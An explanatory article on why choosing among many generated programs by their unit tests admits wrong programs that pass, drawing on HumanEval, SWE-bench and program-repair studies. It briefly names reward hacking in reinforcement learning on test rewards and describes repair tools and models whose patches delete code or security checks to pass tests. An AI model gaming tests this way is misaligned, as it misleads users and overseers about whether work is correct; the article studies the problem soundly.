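# Why selecting among many candidate programs lets through wrong programs that pass the tests

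## Generating many programs and keeping those that pass

Program generation means producing working code from a description of what the code should do. Today the code is usually written by a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and code. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same description yields different programs on different runs, some right and some wrong. A common way to use this variation is to generate many programs for one task, run them all on a set of tests and keep one that passes.

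The gain can be large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) applied the method to SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues reported in open-source software. An openly available model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250 attempts. They counted an issue as solved when at least one attempt passed the project's own tests, so a wrong repair that passed would also have counted.

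Brown and colleagues also noted that success requires at least one correct program in the collection and a way to find it among the others. The chance that at least one of n programs is correct is called solution coverage, which is different from test coverage, the share of a program that the tests exercise. For code, they considered the second condition largely met because tests can select programs automatically. But tests meet that condition only to the extent that they reject wrong programs, and they don't reject all of them.

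### A task, its tests and a program that passes them

A unit test checks one piece of a program by running it on a fixed input and comparing the result with what the test's author expects. In Python, a test is often a single line beginning with `assert`, which raises an error if the comparison fails. The copy of the HumanEval benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, has several such lines under each task.

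HumanEval is a set of 164 Python tasks. Each entry on OpenAI's dataset card has a prompt, a reference solution and tests. Task 30 (HumanEval/30) is very easy. Its prompt, which *CodeCoT* (2023) reprints, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list, and gives two examples. In one, the function should return 2, 5, 6 for the list -1, 2, -4, 5, 6. Both examples contain only whole numbers.

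The first line below is all a correct program needs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the second line, written by an older code-writing model called CodeGen-6B, as an example of a wrong program that passes the tests.

```
return [item for item in l if item > 0]
return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The only difference is `int`, which drops everything after the decimal point. The original tests for HumanEval/30 contain only whole numbers, which `int` leaves unchanged, so the second program passes them all. But for the list 0.5, 2.7, -1, it returns 0 and 2. Neither number is in the list, and 0 is not positive.

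A candidate is any program that a generator (a language model or some other search procedure) produces for a task. The visible tests are those used to accept, rank or reward candidates. They are called visible because the selection uses their results, although the model that writes the programs may never have them in its prompt. Hidden tests are not used in the selection, but afterwards, to estimate whether an accepted program is correct. Usage in the literature varies. For instance, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes HumanEval's test suite as hidden, but under the definitions above, the suite is visible in any experiment that uses it to select programs.

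An overfit program is one that passes the visible tests and gives a wrong result on some other input the task covers. CodeGen-6B's answer to HumanEval/30 is an example, exposed by hidden tests from HumanEval+. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes HumanEval+, an extension of HumanEval that averages 764.1 tests per task. Its makers altered existing inputs to make new ones, then compared each program's output with that of a reference solution.

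Hidden tests only estimate correctness, and they can both pass wrong programs and fail correct ones. The work on HumanEval+ found faults in HumanEval's own reference solutions. One of these solutions, a date checker for HumanEval/124, combines its conditions in the wrong order and so rejects the 31st day of any month, but none of the original test inputs revealed the fault. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 tasks from a second benchmark, MBPP, because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly due to a fault in the checking code when it handled very large numbers. For the remaining tasks, they assumed that a program passing the full extended suite is correct. If some of those programs are wrong, the true number of overfit programs is higher than they reported.

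### Three ways to select with tests

In best-of-n sampling, the generator draws n candidates for a task and the system submits one of them. Some systems draw only a handful, but Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 per problem in contest programming and mathematics. They cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests whose results were still improving at a million candidates.

There are two common rules for choosing which candidate to submit. Under accept/reject selection, the system submits a candidate that passes all visible tests, or nothing if none does. Under score-based selection, it always submits the candidate with the highest score, for example the one that passes the most tests. Iyengar (2026) analyses both rules in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. For accept/reject selection with a random choice among the accepted candidates, the chance of submitting a correct program to a given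 task is the chance that at least one candidate passes multiplied by the fraction of passing candidates that are correct. More samples raise the first factor but don't change the second. On HumanEval/30, neither rule separates the correct line from the one with `int`, because both pass every test. If the generator writes them equally often, each is equally likely to be chosen over the other.

Filtering by visible tests keeps every candidate that passes instead of a single one. Developers use it to build training data by letting a model attempt many tasks, discarding the failures and training the next model on the rest. Stroebl and colleagues point out that imperfect tests put mislabelled examples into this data. A collection built from HumanEval/30 would include the needless `int` as an example of good practice.

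Unlike the other two forms, reinforcement learning on unit-test rewards changes the generator. The model writes candidates, a program runs the visible tests, and training makes the model more likely to write candidates that resemble the successful ones. The reward may be all or nothing, or it may grow with the number of tests passed. Some systems also return the test results to the model as text. In *RLEF* (2024), which combines reinforcement learning with such feedback, the model receives a list of failed tests with their error messages and a request to try again. A best-of-n run leaves CodeGen-6B exactly as likely to write `int` as before, whereas a reward for passing reinforces that overfitting whenever it appears in a successful program. In worse cases, known as reward hacking, a model gets a high reward without doing the task.

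### Four meanings of "more wrong programs get through"

A claim that heavier selection lets more wrong programs through can refer to at least four quantities. The first is the number of wrong programs that pass the visible tests. The second is the wrong share, the fraction of accepted programs that are wrong. The third is the chance that the program a user receives is wrong, which matters more to a user who receives only one. The fourth is the gap between measured and true quality, for example the percentage of visible tests the submitted program passes minus the percentage of hidden tests it passes.

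An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a generator faces 100 tasks of equal difficulty. Of its candidates, 10% are correct and pass every test. Another 5% are overfit and pass all the visible tests but only 80% of the hidden ones. The remaining 85% are plainly broken and pass half of the visible tests and half of the hidden ones. The system breaks ties at random. The table gives the average outcome for three values of n.

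| | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates over all 100 tasks | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct programs that pass the visible tests | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong programs that pass the visible tests | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong share | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Tasks with a wrong submission, score-based selection | 90 | 46 | 33 |
| Tasks with a wrong submission, accept/reject selection | 5 | 27 | 33 |
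| Gap between visible and hidden score, score-based selection | 1.0 points | 5.4 points | 6.7 points |

The number of wrong programs that pass grows a hundredfold only because the number of candidates does, while the share that are wrong stays the same.

As n grows, the chance of a wrong submission falls under the score-based rule and rises under the accept/reject rule, although both use the same candidates and tests. At n = 1, the score-based system has to submit its only candidate, which is usually broken, so extra candidates can only help. The accept/reject system submits nothing for 85 of the 100 tasks at n = 1. Extra candidates let it submit programs for more of those tasks, and a third of these programs are overfit while the rest are correct. A third of its submissions are wrong at every n, so whether its record gets worse depends on how one counts tasks with no submission.

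The gap between the visible and hidden scores grows from 1.0 to 6.7 points, yet the submitted programs' average hidden score rises from 56.5% to 93.3% over the same range. Programs can therefore improve even as the visible score overstates their quality by more.

The steady 33% depends on the assumption that all tasks are equally hard. Stroebl and colleagues found that on HumanEval+, where tasks vary in difficulty, the share of submitted programs that are wrong rises with the number of attempts.

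### Two rates under one name

Much confusion in this literature arises because papers use "false positive rate" for two different conditional probabilities. One is the false acceptance rate, P(pass | wrong), which is the chance that a wrong candidate passes the visible tests. The other is the wrong share, P(wrong | pass), which is the chance that a passing candidate is wrong.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper on automated security checks, gives an example of how the false acceptance rate can differ from the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. In the example, 1% of candidates are correct, and the check accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are correct and 90 of these pass. The other 9,900 are wrong and 99 of these pass. The false acceptance rate is only 1%, but 99 of the 189 accepted candidates, or about 52%, are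 wrong, because there were far more wrong candidates to begin with.

The two rates can move in opposite directions on the same data as models get stronger. Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the wrong share and find that it is higher for weaker models. Iyengar uses the term for the false acceptance rate, computes it from the HumanEval samples that Stroebl and colleagues released, and finds that it is higher for stronger models, at 31% for GPT-4o compared with 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small, older model. This result is better treated as a separate finding than as a replication, as Iyengar presents it, because it concerns a different quantity and shows the opposite trend.

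Both findings can be true. In a hypothetical example, the weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time, the strong model does so 90% of the time, and correct programs always pass. With Iyengar's two rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's mistakes are harder for the tests to catch, perhaps because they are near misses like the `int` mistake, but there are far fewer of them.

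### Filtering, no filtering and heavier selection

None of this makes filtering a bad idea. *Odds Law* (2026) states the basic relation, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(correct | pass) / P(wrong | pass) = [P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong)] × [P(correct) / P(wrong)]

Passing multiplies the odds that a program is correct by the pass rate of correct programs divided by the pass rate of wrong ones. In the security example, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the ratio is 90, so the odds after passing are 90 to 99, and the share of wrong candidates falls from 99% to 52%. Filtering lowers that share whenever correct programs pass more often than wrong ones, and leaves it unchanged if both pass equally often. Even the whole-number tests of HumanEval/30 easily meet this condition. They do not catch the `int` error, but they remove every program that crashes on their inputs or leaves the negative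 numbers in.

A filtered set of programs is thus normally better than an unfiltered one. The puzzle is why the wrong share can rise when a system that already filters selects more heavily, with 10,000 candidates instead of 10, a search for the very highest score, or longer training against the same tests. The relation above does not explain this, because it describes a single candidate from a fixed generator on a task with fixed pass rates and does not include n. Heavier selection can change which tasks contribute an accepted program, which candidate is chosen, and, in reinforcement learning, what the generator writes.

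## Why finite tests do not settle what a program does

All of these changes matter only because some wrong programs pass the visible tests in the first place. That such programs exist follows from a short argument about underdetermination, the philosopher's word for evidence that fits more than one hypothesis. Here the evidence is a set of test results and the hypotheses are programs. The argument has three premises:

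1. A test constrains what a program does on one input.
2. The tests try fewer inputs than the task covers.
3. A candidate's results on the tested inputs do not fix its results on the others.

If all three hold, a candidate can pass every test, just as a correct program would, and still be wrong on an untested input.

### Whether the premises hold

Premise 1 overstates what many tests check, because a test may not check the output at all. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with the developers' fixes and tests. A charting library threw an exception when drawing a chart with no data. The repair tool jKali added a line at the top of the drawing method that made it return immediately, so it drew nothing. The patch passes the tests because they check only that drawing raises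 no exception, but the patched method's output is wrong even for the charts used in the tests.

A test can also run the faulty line, check the output properly and still pass. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a function that should return the middle one of three numbers x, y and z. When y ≤ x < z, the function returns y instead of x. The input 3, 3, 5 runs this faulty line but gives the right answer, because x and y are equal. The input 2, 1, 3 gives 1 instead of 2. Four of the example's six tests together run every line that all six run, and the faulty function passes those four.

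To see how common this is, Abou Assi and colleagues added code to 395 buggy program versions from Defects4J to record when a run reached the fault and when the fault put the program into a wrong internal state. For every failing test, they found about 38 that passed even though the program had entered a wrong state. In those passing runs, a later step discarded the error before it reached the output, so full test coverage is weak evidence that a program is right.

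Premise 2 is true of nearly all tasks except very small ones. A function of five yes-or-no inputs has 32 possible input combinations, so 32 tests can try them all. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to get through them. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, made the general point around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

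### How many functions pass

Whether premise 3 holds depends on which programs are possible. For example, if a function takes five yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no, it may give either answer on each of the 32 input combinations, so there are 2^32 possible functions, about 4.3 billion. Each distinct test fixes one answer and so halves the number of functions that pass.

| Distinct tests | Inputs left untested | Functions that pass every test |
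|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 10 | 22 | 4,194,304 |
| 20 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 31 | 1 | 2 |
| 32 | 0 | 1 |

There are 2^32 functions that return one bit for each of 32 possible inputs. After tests on 20 of those inputs, 2^12 = 4,096 functions still pass, and only one of them is correct. Twelve of the wrong functions err on a single input, but on average the wrong functions err on about six, or 19% of all inputs. Even after 31 tests, one wrong function still passes.

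The number only halves with each test because the answer on one input does not limit the answer on the next. In a narrower class of functions, the answers on a few inputs can determine all the others. Two points determine a straight line, for example, and d + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree at most d. This is because the difference between two such polynomials is also a polynomial of degree at most d, and unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at no more than d points. Two different polynomials in the class therefore cannot agree on d + 1 points. Premise 3 is false for this class, and d + 1 tests settle the results for infinitely many inputs.

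That guarantee holds only when the degree is limited. The line y = x is the only line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the curve y = x² also passes through both points, as does the graph of x plus any multiple of x(x − 1).

Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, proved a general version of this contrast for program synthesis, in which a tool searches for a program within a grammar, a list of the building blocks it may use. If the grammar can express only one function, the tool needs no examples. If the grammar can express every function from a finite set of inputs to a set of outputs, every tool has some task it cannot solve without an example for every input. The result is strong because it holds even under a lenient definition of success, which counts a tool as able to learn from m examples if it succeeds from at least one set of m examples.

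Decades earlier, testing theorists had made explicit that whether tests are adequate depends on which alternative programs are considered. In *Two Notions of Correctness and Their Relation to Testing*, Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin (1982) considered tests that are adequate relative to a neighbourhood of a program, meaning that every program in the neighbourhood either fails a test or behaves identically to the original. They linked whether a computer can find such tests to whether it can decide if two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do in general. In *Assessing Test Data Adequacy through Program Inference*, Elaine Weyuker (1983) asked whether someone who saw only the tests could reconstruct the program from them. By that standard, the whole-number tests of HumanEval/30 are inadequate, since someone could as readily infer the program with `int` from them as the one without.

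A general-purpose language has nothing like a limit on degree. A Python program can always contain one more `if` that changes the result for one input. In the extreme case, the program just stores the expected output for each test. So premise 3 holds for practically every coding task that has untested inputs.

### Counting programs and weighing them

One objection is that real generators are more likely to produce sensible programs. Most of the 4,095 wrong functions above are arbitrary patterns of yes and no that no programmer would write and that a model trained on programmers' code will hardly ever produce.

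The objection is correct about what the count can show. A large number of wrong programs that could pass implies nothing about the wrong share, which depends on how often the generator writes them. Let W be the total probability that the generator gives to wrong programs that pass, and R the total probability that it gives to correct ones, assuming that correct programs always pass. Then, for one task:

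wrong share = W / (W + R)

If a generator picked among the 4.3 billion functions with equal probability, 4,095 in 4,096 of the programs that passed the tests would be wrong, or 99.98%. If it instead wrote the right function 10% of the time and the 4,095 wrong ones a combined 1% of the time, only 9% of the accepted programs would be wrong, although the same 4,096 functions pass the same 20 tests. The share can also be high when few wrong programs pass. If only one passes, but the generator writes it 30% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, 75% of the accepted programs are wrong.

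So the fact that many wrong programs pass does not show that most passing programs are wrong. The underdetermination argument still holds, because it concerns what the tests can rule out. Since the tests can't separate right from wrong among the programs that pass, the choice depends on which programs the generator tends to produce, and it may favor wrong ones. A programmer might plausibly write the needless `int` in HumanEval/30. In program repair, a very simple patch that passes often deletes the code under test, as the evidence below shows.

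### How many tests a number of candidates requires

Tests chosen at random allow a more exact statement. Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction e of the inputs that users will give it, and that each test uses an input drawn independently from the same distribution. One test misses the fault with chance 1 − e. All m tests miss it with chance

(1 − e)^m

A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of passing 100 independent, randomly chosen tests. Among 1,000 such programs, about 6 pass on average.

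The chance that at least one of N wrong programs passes is at most the sum of their separate chances. This holds even though all of them face the same tests, because the chance that any of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. With N programs that are each wrong on a fraction e of inputs or more,

P(some wrong program passes) ≤ N (1 − e)^m ≤ N exp(−em)

To keep the right-hand side below a chosen risk δ, it is enough to have

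m ≥ (1/e) ln(N/δ)

The table uses e = 0.05 and a risk of 1%.

| Wrong candidates | Average number that pass 100 tests | Tests that keep the chance of any survivor below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 231 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,900 | 369 |

The figures in the last column are slightly higher than necessary because the exponential form is a conservative approximation. The exact expression gives 90, 225 and 360. With either form, fewer than 140 extra tests are enough to offset a thousandfold increase in candidates under these conditions, but a fixed test suite does not grow with the number of candidates.

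The bound concerns programs that are wrong fairly often. A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand passes 100 random tests about 90% of the time, and with a million such programs, it takes about 18,400 tests to keep the risk that any of them passes to the same 1%. The faulty median function is much easier to catch. It is wrong whenever y is the smallest of the three numbers and z is the largest. For random distinct numbers, that is one of six equally likely orders, so 25 random tests reduce its chance of passing to about 1%.

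The bound also does not give the share of passing programs that are wrong, because it does not count the correct ones. Along with the six wrong programs that pass all 100 tests, there may be one correct program or hundreds.

### When the bound fails

The calculation assumes that tests resemble real use, but they seldom do. A wrong program's chance of passing depends on its error rate on the kinds of inputs that the tests sample. The `int` program for HumanEval/30 passes any number of whole-number tests, even if users often supply decimals.

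Xiong and colleagues give a less obvious example. A text-replacement method in Defects4J crashed on missing entries in its lists, and the correct fix was to skip those entries. The repair tool Nopol instead made the method's whole loop depend on the setting `repeat`, which has nothing to do with the fault. In the tests, `repeat` happened to be true wherever the original program had passed and false wherever it had failed, so the patch stopped the crash in the failing tests without affecting the passing ones. It would also have passed additional tests with the same accidental pattern.

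Tests that a person selects can also do better than random ones. A tester who suspects the date-handling code will try the 31st of a month, whereas only about 1 in 52 random dates is a 31st. The formula can therefore underestimate a good tester's chance of catching a fault, as well as overestimate a careless tester's.

The calculation also assumes that the candidates were generated without using the tests, which is not true of many generators. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, that add conditions to existing code. In the standard versions of these systems, a condition compares a variable with a constant taken from the values the variable held while the failing tests were running. If a variable equaled 17 in the failing test, one of the candidates is a patch that acts only when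 it equals 17. Such a program passes that test by construction, so (1 − e)^m no longer gives its chance of passing. The formula also doesn't apply to code from a language model that has the tests in its prompt or revises its code after reading which tests failed.

The bound still holds if N counts every program that the generator might have written, whatever the tests had been. There are fewer than 2^801 programs of up to 100 characters, at eight bits per character. With N set to 2^801, the formula gives about 11,200 tests for an error rate of 5% and a risk of 1%, nearly 15 times the average for a HumanEval+ task. In machine learning, such results are called Occam bounds, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. There are fewer short programs than long ones, so a short program that passes needs fewer tests to support it. The 11,200 tests are enough even in the worst case,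 and a real generator that concentrates on a few likely programs may need far fewer.

### Early evidence from program repair

The first large body of evidence on wrong programs that pass their tests came from automated program repair, some years before language models wrote much code. A repair system takes a faulty program and a test suite that includes at least one test the program fails. It uses a search procedure to generate many small edits, called patches, then filters them by visible tests, keeping those that make the program pass every test. In a survey of the field, Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) describe a test suite as an incomplete specification of what a program should do and treat overfitting to it as a key challenge.

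GenProg, the best-known system, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They found that many patches did not even produce the right outputs on the test inputs. These patches had passed because some test scripts checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error. The researchers corrected the scripts, examined the patches that still passed, and wrote new tests to expose the wrong ones.

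| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Bugs reported as fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Bugs with a patch that passes the corrected tests | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

GenProg and AE therefore each had no correct patch for 89% of the bugs for which they had a passing patch, and the share was 80% for RSRepair. Later papers sometimes give higher figures. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) cites overfitting rates of 92% to 98% for the same three systems. Those rates appear to be percentages of all the bugs attempted, which counts a bug with no passing patch as overfitting.

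Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as cutting out a block of code or returning early from a function. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that can only make deletions. It found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many in each case as any of the three more elaborate systems. Some of the deletions removed security checks and introduced new vulnerabilities. The existing tests exercised the deleted features lightly or not at all, so a patch could remove a failing feature and still pass.

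A further experiment helps explain the high wrong share. Qi and colleagues reran GenProg on the bugs for which it had produced wrong patches, using tests that exposed those patches, and it found none that passed. They considered two explanations, that the correct patches lay outside the set GenProg could write or that its search was too inefficient to reach them. The first has some independent support. SPR's larger set of possible patches contained a correct one for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could write only 3 of those correct patches. In the terms used above, R was close to zero for most bugs, and when a generator cannot write the correct program, every program that passes the tests is wrong.

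Qi and colleagues judged correctness by inspection and by tests they wrote to defeat particular patches. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues pointed out that researchers had been using the same tests to produce patches and to judge them, so they judged patches with a second, independent test suite. On programs that already passed most of their tests, the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Smith and colleagues measured novice programmers the same way and found that the novices also overfit, and that the tools did no worse than the novices. Evidently, anyone who stops working once the tests pass can overfit to them, even without an automated search.

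Finite tests also make it hard to decide which patches are wrong. Ye and colleagues collected 638 patches for Defects4J from 14 repair systems, of which human analysts had labelled 381 as overfitting and 257 as correct. To check these labels, Ye and colleagues generated about 4.5 million tests from the developers' fixes and ran them on the patches. The tests exposed 274 of the 381 overfitting patches (72%) and missed the rest. They also exposed 10 patches that had been labelled correct. In six other cases a correct patch failed, for instance because a generated test used an input that the program was not meant to handle.

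Human judgement was no more reliable. Three systems produced the same patch for one bug in the charting library. The developers of one system labelled it correct, those of another labelled it overfitting, and those of the third could not tell. After exchanging emails, the two groups that had doubted the patch agreed that it was correct. Any published figure for the share of wrong patches from repair systems, including those above, carries some error of this kind.

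### Larger search spaces

If a system cannot write the correct patch, one remedy is to let it write more kinds of patches. Long and Rinard measured the effect of doing this. They tested SPR and Prophet on 69 real bugs in eight open-source programs, using 16 different search spaces, or sets of patches the system may consider. The search spaces varied in the number of places in the program where a patch could go, from 100 to 2,000, and in whether the system could use more elaborate conditions and replacement expressions. Each search ran for up to 12 hours.

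Correct patches were much rarer than wrong patches that passed the tests. For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch. The other 24 bugs usually had one correct patch and never more than four. In SPR's standard search space, excluding the programming language PHP, the search found 2,558 patches that passed the tests, of which 8 were correct.

For PHP, by contrast, the search found 197 passing patches, of which 15 were correct. PHP's test suite has 8,471 tests, while the other seven programs have between 12 and 773. Long and Rinard attribute the difference in results to the tests. They are probably right, but the programs also differ in other ways, and nobody varied the number of tests on one program while keeping everything else fixed. Even with thousands of tests, more than 90% of the passing patches for PHP were wrong.

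Both systems stop at the first patch that passes, so the order they try patches in matters as much as which patches exist. The table compares Prophet's standard search space with the largest one for the 24 bugs that had a correct patch in at least one of the spaces. The average number of patch templates to consider was roughly 12 times higher in the largest space.

| | Other programs (11 bugs), standard | Other programs, largest | PHP (13 bugs), standard | PHP, largest |
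|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch exists in the search space | 6 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| First passing patch is correct | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| First passing patch is wrong | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| No passing patch within 12 hours | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Outside PHP, the larger space held correct patches for nearly twice as many bugs, but Prophet found correct patches for fewer than half as many as it had in the smaller space. The number of timeouts did not change, so the loss came from wrong patches that passed the tests first. For PHP, most of the loss came from running out of time. Long and Rinard name both causes, but a timeout produces no wrong program. Among the bugs that Prophet did patch, the share with a wrong patch rose from 4 of 9 to 7 of 9 outside PHP and from 3 of 13 to 4 of 8 for PHP.

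A smaller change within the same experiment isolates the effect of wrong patches. When Prophet searched the standard 200 places in PHP but could also write more elaborate conditions, there were still correct patches for all 13 bugs and no timeouts, but the number of bugs whose first passing patch was wrong rose from 3 to 6. With the same extra conditions on the same bugs, SPR's number stayed at 3. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a larger space does harm only when the system tries the added wrong patches before the right one.

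Comparing SPR and Prophet also supports the point about weighing programs instead of counting them. The two systems search the same patches and use the same tests, but SPR tries patches in an order its designers wrote by hand, while Prophet uses an order learned from patches by human developers. In the standard search space, which contained correct patches for 19 of the 69 bugs, SPR's first passing patch was correct for 11 and Prophet's for 15. The same wrong patches passed the tests in both cases, but the learned order more often placed a correct patch ahead of them.

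*Ultra-Large Repair Search Space with Automatically Mined Templates* (Martinez and Monperrus, 2017) presents Cardumen, a system that deliberately searches a large space of patches to find as many as possible that pass the tests. Cardumen takes expressions from the program under repair, replaces the variable names with blanks and fills the blanks with every suitable variable in scope. On 356 bugs from Defects4J, it produced 8,935 passing patches for 77 of them, an average of 116 for each. This shows how loosely a developer's test suite can constrain a one-line change, though many of the patches may behave identically and the count doesn't measure how many are correct.

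Padhi and colleagues define a grammar's potential for overfitting as the number of programs in it that fit all the examples but are wrong. They prove that if one grammar contains another, its potential for overfitting is at least as high on any set of examples, because every wrong program in the smaller grammar that fits the examples is also in the larger one. The theorem does not cover the share of fitting programs that are wrong, which could fall if the larger grammar also adds correct programs.

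Their experiments used a different kind of system, in which a verifier checks each candidate against a formal specification. In each round, the tool proposes a program that fits the examples so far, and the verifier either proves it correct or returns an input on which it is wrong. That input is added to the examples for the next round. Because the verifier rejects every wrong program, wrong candidates lead to extra rounds and failures to finish. Each extra round means that another candidate fitted all the examples but was wrong, and a system with tests alone would have accepted it.

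Padhi and colleagues ran five such tools on 180 problems with six increasingly rich grammars, from simple equalities up to arbitrary integer arithmetic. The problems asked for loop invariants, which are statements that remain true on every pass through a loop and help prove a program correct. As the grammars grew richer, every tool failed on some problems it had solved with a poorer grammar. For example, CVC4 failed on 21 problems when the grammar included multiplication by a constant, though it could solve them without that operation.

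To find out how much of the slowdown came from overfitting, the study counted the rounds that another tool, LoopInvGen, needed. In 67% of the cases where a richer grammar slowed the tool down, the number of rounds stayed the same, which points to the size of the search. In 27% the number of rounds rose, which points to overfitting. On one problem, LoopInvGen needed 19 rounds and a third of a second with the second-poorest grammar, but 88 rounds and 68 seconds with the richest. A middle grammar took 57 rounds and produced the same answer as the richest, so the richest grammar's additional expressions had contributed only wrong candidates.

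### Patches written by language models

The problem has persisted beyond the systems in which researchers first found it. In *ComPass*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) still describe overfitting patches as a key concern in program repair. They collected 2,274 passing patches for Defects4J from more than 30 tools to train a model to distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. Researchers now more often evaluate language models on the issues in SWE-bench, whose tests come from the developers' own fixes.

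As the objection about sensible generators would predict, a language model does better than GenProg. It has seen a great deal of human code and can write correct fixes that GenProg could not, so R is much higher, but W is still above zero. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu, 2025) examined patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had screened. SWE-bench ran only the test files that the developers had changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran the projects' full test suites, 7.8% of the patches that had counted as correct failed. They also generated inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix might behave differently, and found such differences in 29.6% of the passing patches. Different behaviour is not always wrong, since an issue report may allow several reasonable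 fixes, but by their manual inspection, 28.6% of the patches that behaved differently were certainly incorrect.

*UTBoost* (Boxi Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench. It identified 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that had been submitted and had passed the original tests. The wrong patches were concentrated in a few tasks, where one missing test could let through patches from many different systems.

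## What filtering does on one task and across many tasks

On a single task, with the same generator and tests, drawing more candidates makes a system more likely to submit a program but doesn't change how often a submitted program is wrong. Across many tasks, the share of submitted programs that are wrong can still rise, because the extra candidates produce passing programs for tasks that had none before, and on those tasks most of the passing programs may be wrong.

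### One task

Suppose that each candidate for a task is correct with chance p, independently of the others. Correct candidates pass the visible tests with chance t, and wrong ones pass with chance f, the false acceptance rate. Let a be the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all:

a = tp

s = tp + f(1 − p)

Now let the system draw candidates one at a time and submit the first that passes. It submits a correct program on attempt k if the first k − 1 candidates fail the tests, which has chance (1 − s)^(k−1), and candidate k is correct and passes, which has chance a. Adding this up over n attempts gives a geometric series:

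success = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(n−1) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n)

Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that draws all n candidates and then picks at random among those that pass. The proof gives every candidate a random arrival time. The first passing candidate to arrive is then a random choice from all those that pass, so taking it has the same chance of success as picking at random.

The term 1 − (1 − s)^n is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and a/s is the chance that a passing candidate is correct. The share of passing candidates that are wrong is therefore 1 − a/s, which does not depend on n. The table gives these values for a task where 13% of candidates are correct, and all of the correct candidates and a quarter of the wrong ones pass, so a = 0.13 and s = 0.3475.

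| Attempts | Correct submission | Wrong submission | Wrong share | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 22% | 63% | 13% |
| 2 | 21% | 36% | 63% | 24% |
| 5 | 33% | 55% | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | 37% | 62% | 63% | 75% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 63% | nearly 100% |

As the system draws more candidates, correct and wrong submissions both become more common, in a fixed proportion, until it almost always submits something. Drawing more candidates doesn't help after that, or on any task where one has already passed, so a system can save money by stopping at the first pass. In Iyengar's simulations on contest problems, stopping at the first accepted program succeeded about as often as drawing the full number and used 5% to 25% less computation.

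The formula depends on the candidates being independent draws from an unchanging generator. Near-duplicate programs aren't independent, and Iyengar notes that they may bias the predictions when n is large. A system that returns failed tests to the model between attempts also violates the condition, because p and f may differ from one attempt to the next. The wrong share could then change with n even on one task.

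*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for verifiers that give a score. On a single problem, accuracy depends on the shape of the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the acceptance rate of correct answers against that of wrong ones as the passing score varies. The paper also shows that results from a few samples cannot in general predict results from many. A fixed pass/fail test suite has only one passing score, so on a single task the share of wrong programs among those that pass is the same at small n and large n. Across several tasks, results at small n can be a misleading guide to results at large n, even with a fixed suite.

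### The gap between coverage and success

The last column of the table gives solution coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches 100% as n grows if the generator can write a correct program at all. The success rate levels off at a/s, which is 37% here. After 10 attempts, the collection has a 75% chance of containing a correct program, but a system that chooses at random among the programs that pass has only half that chance of submitting one.

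With few attempts, success stays close to coverage, or as Iyengar puts it, small budgets behave as if the verifier were perfect. If correct programs always pass, success can fall short of coverage only when some wrong program also passes, and the chance of that is at most n × f(1 − p). How long this lasts depends on f, the false acceptance rate. If f is 1%, success after ten attempts is within 10 percentage points of coverage, but after a hundred the bound gives no useful guarantee.

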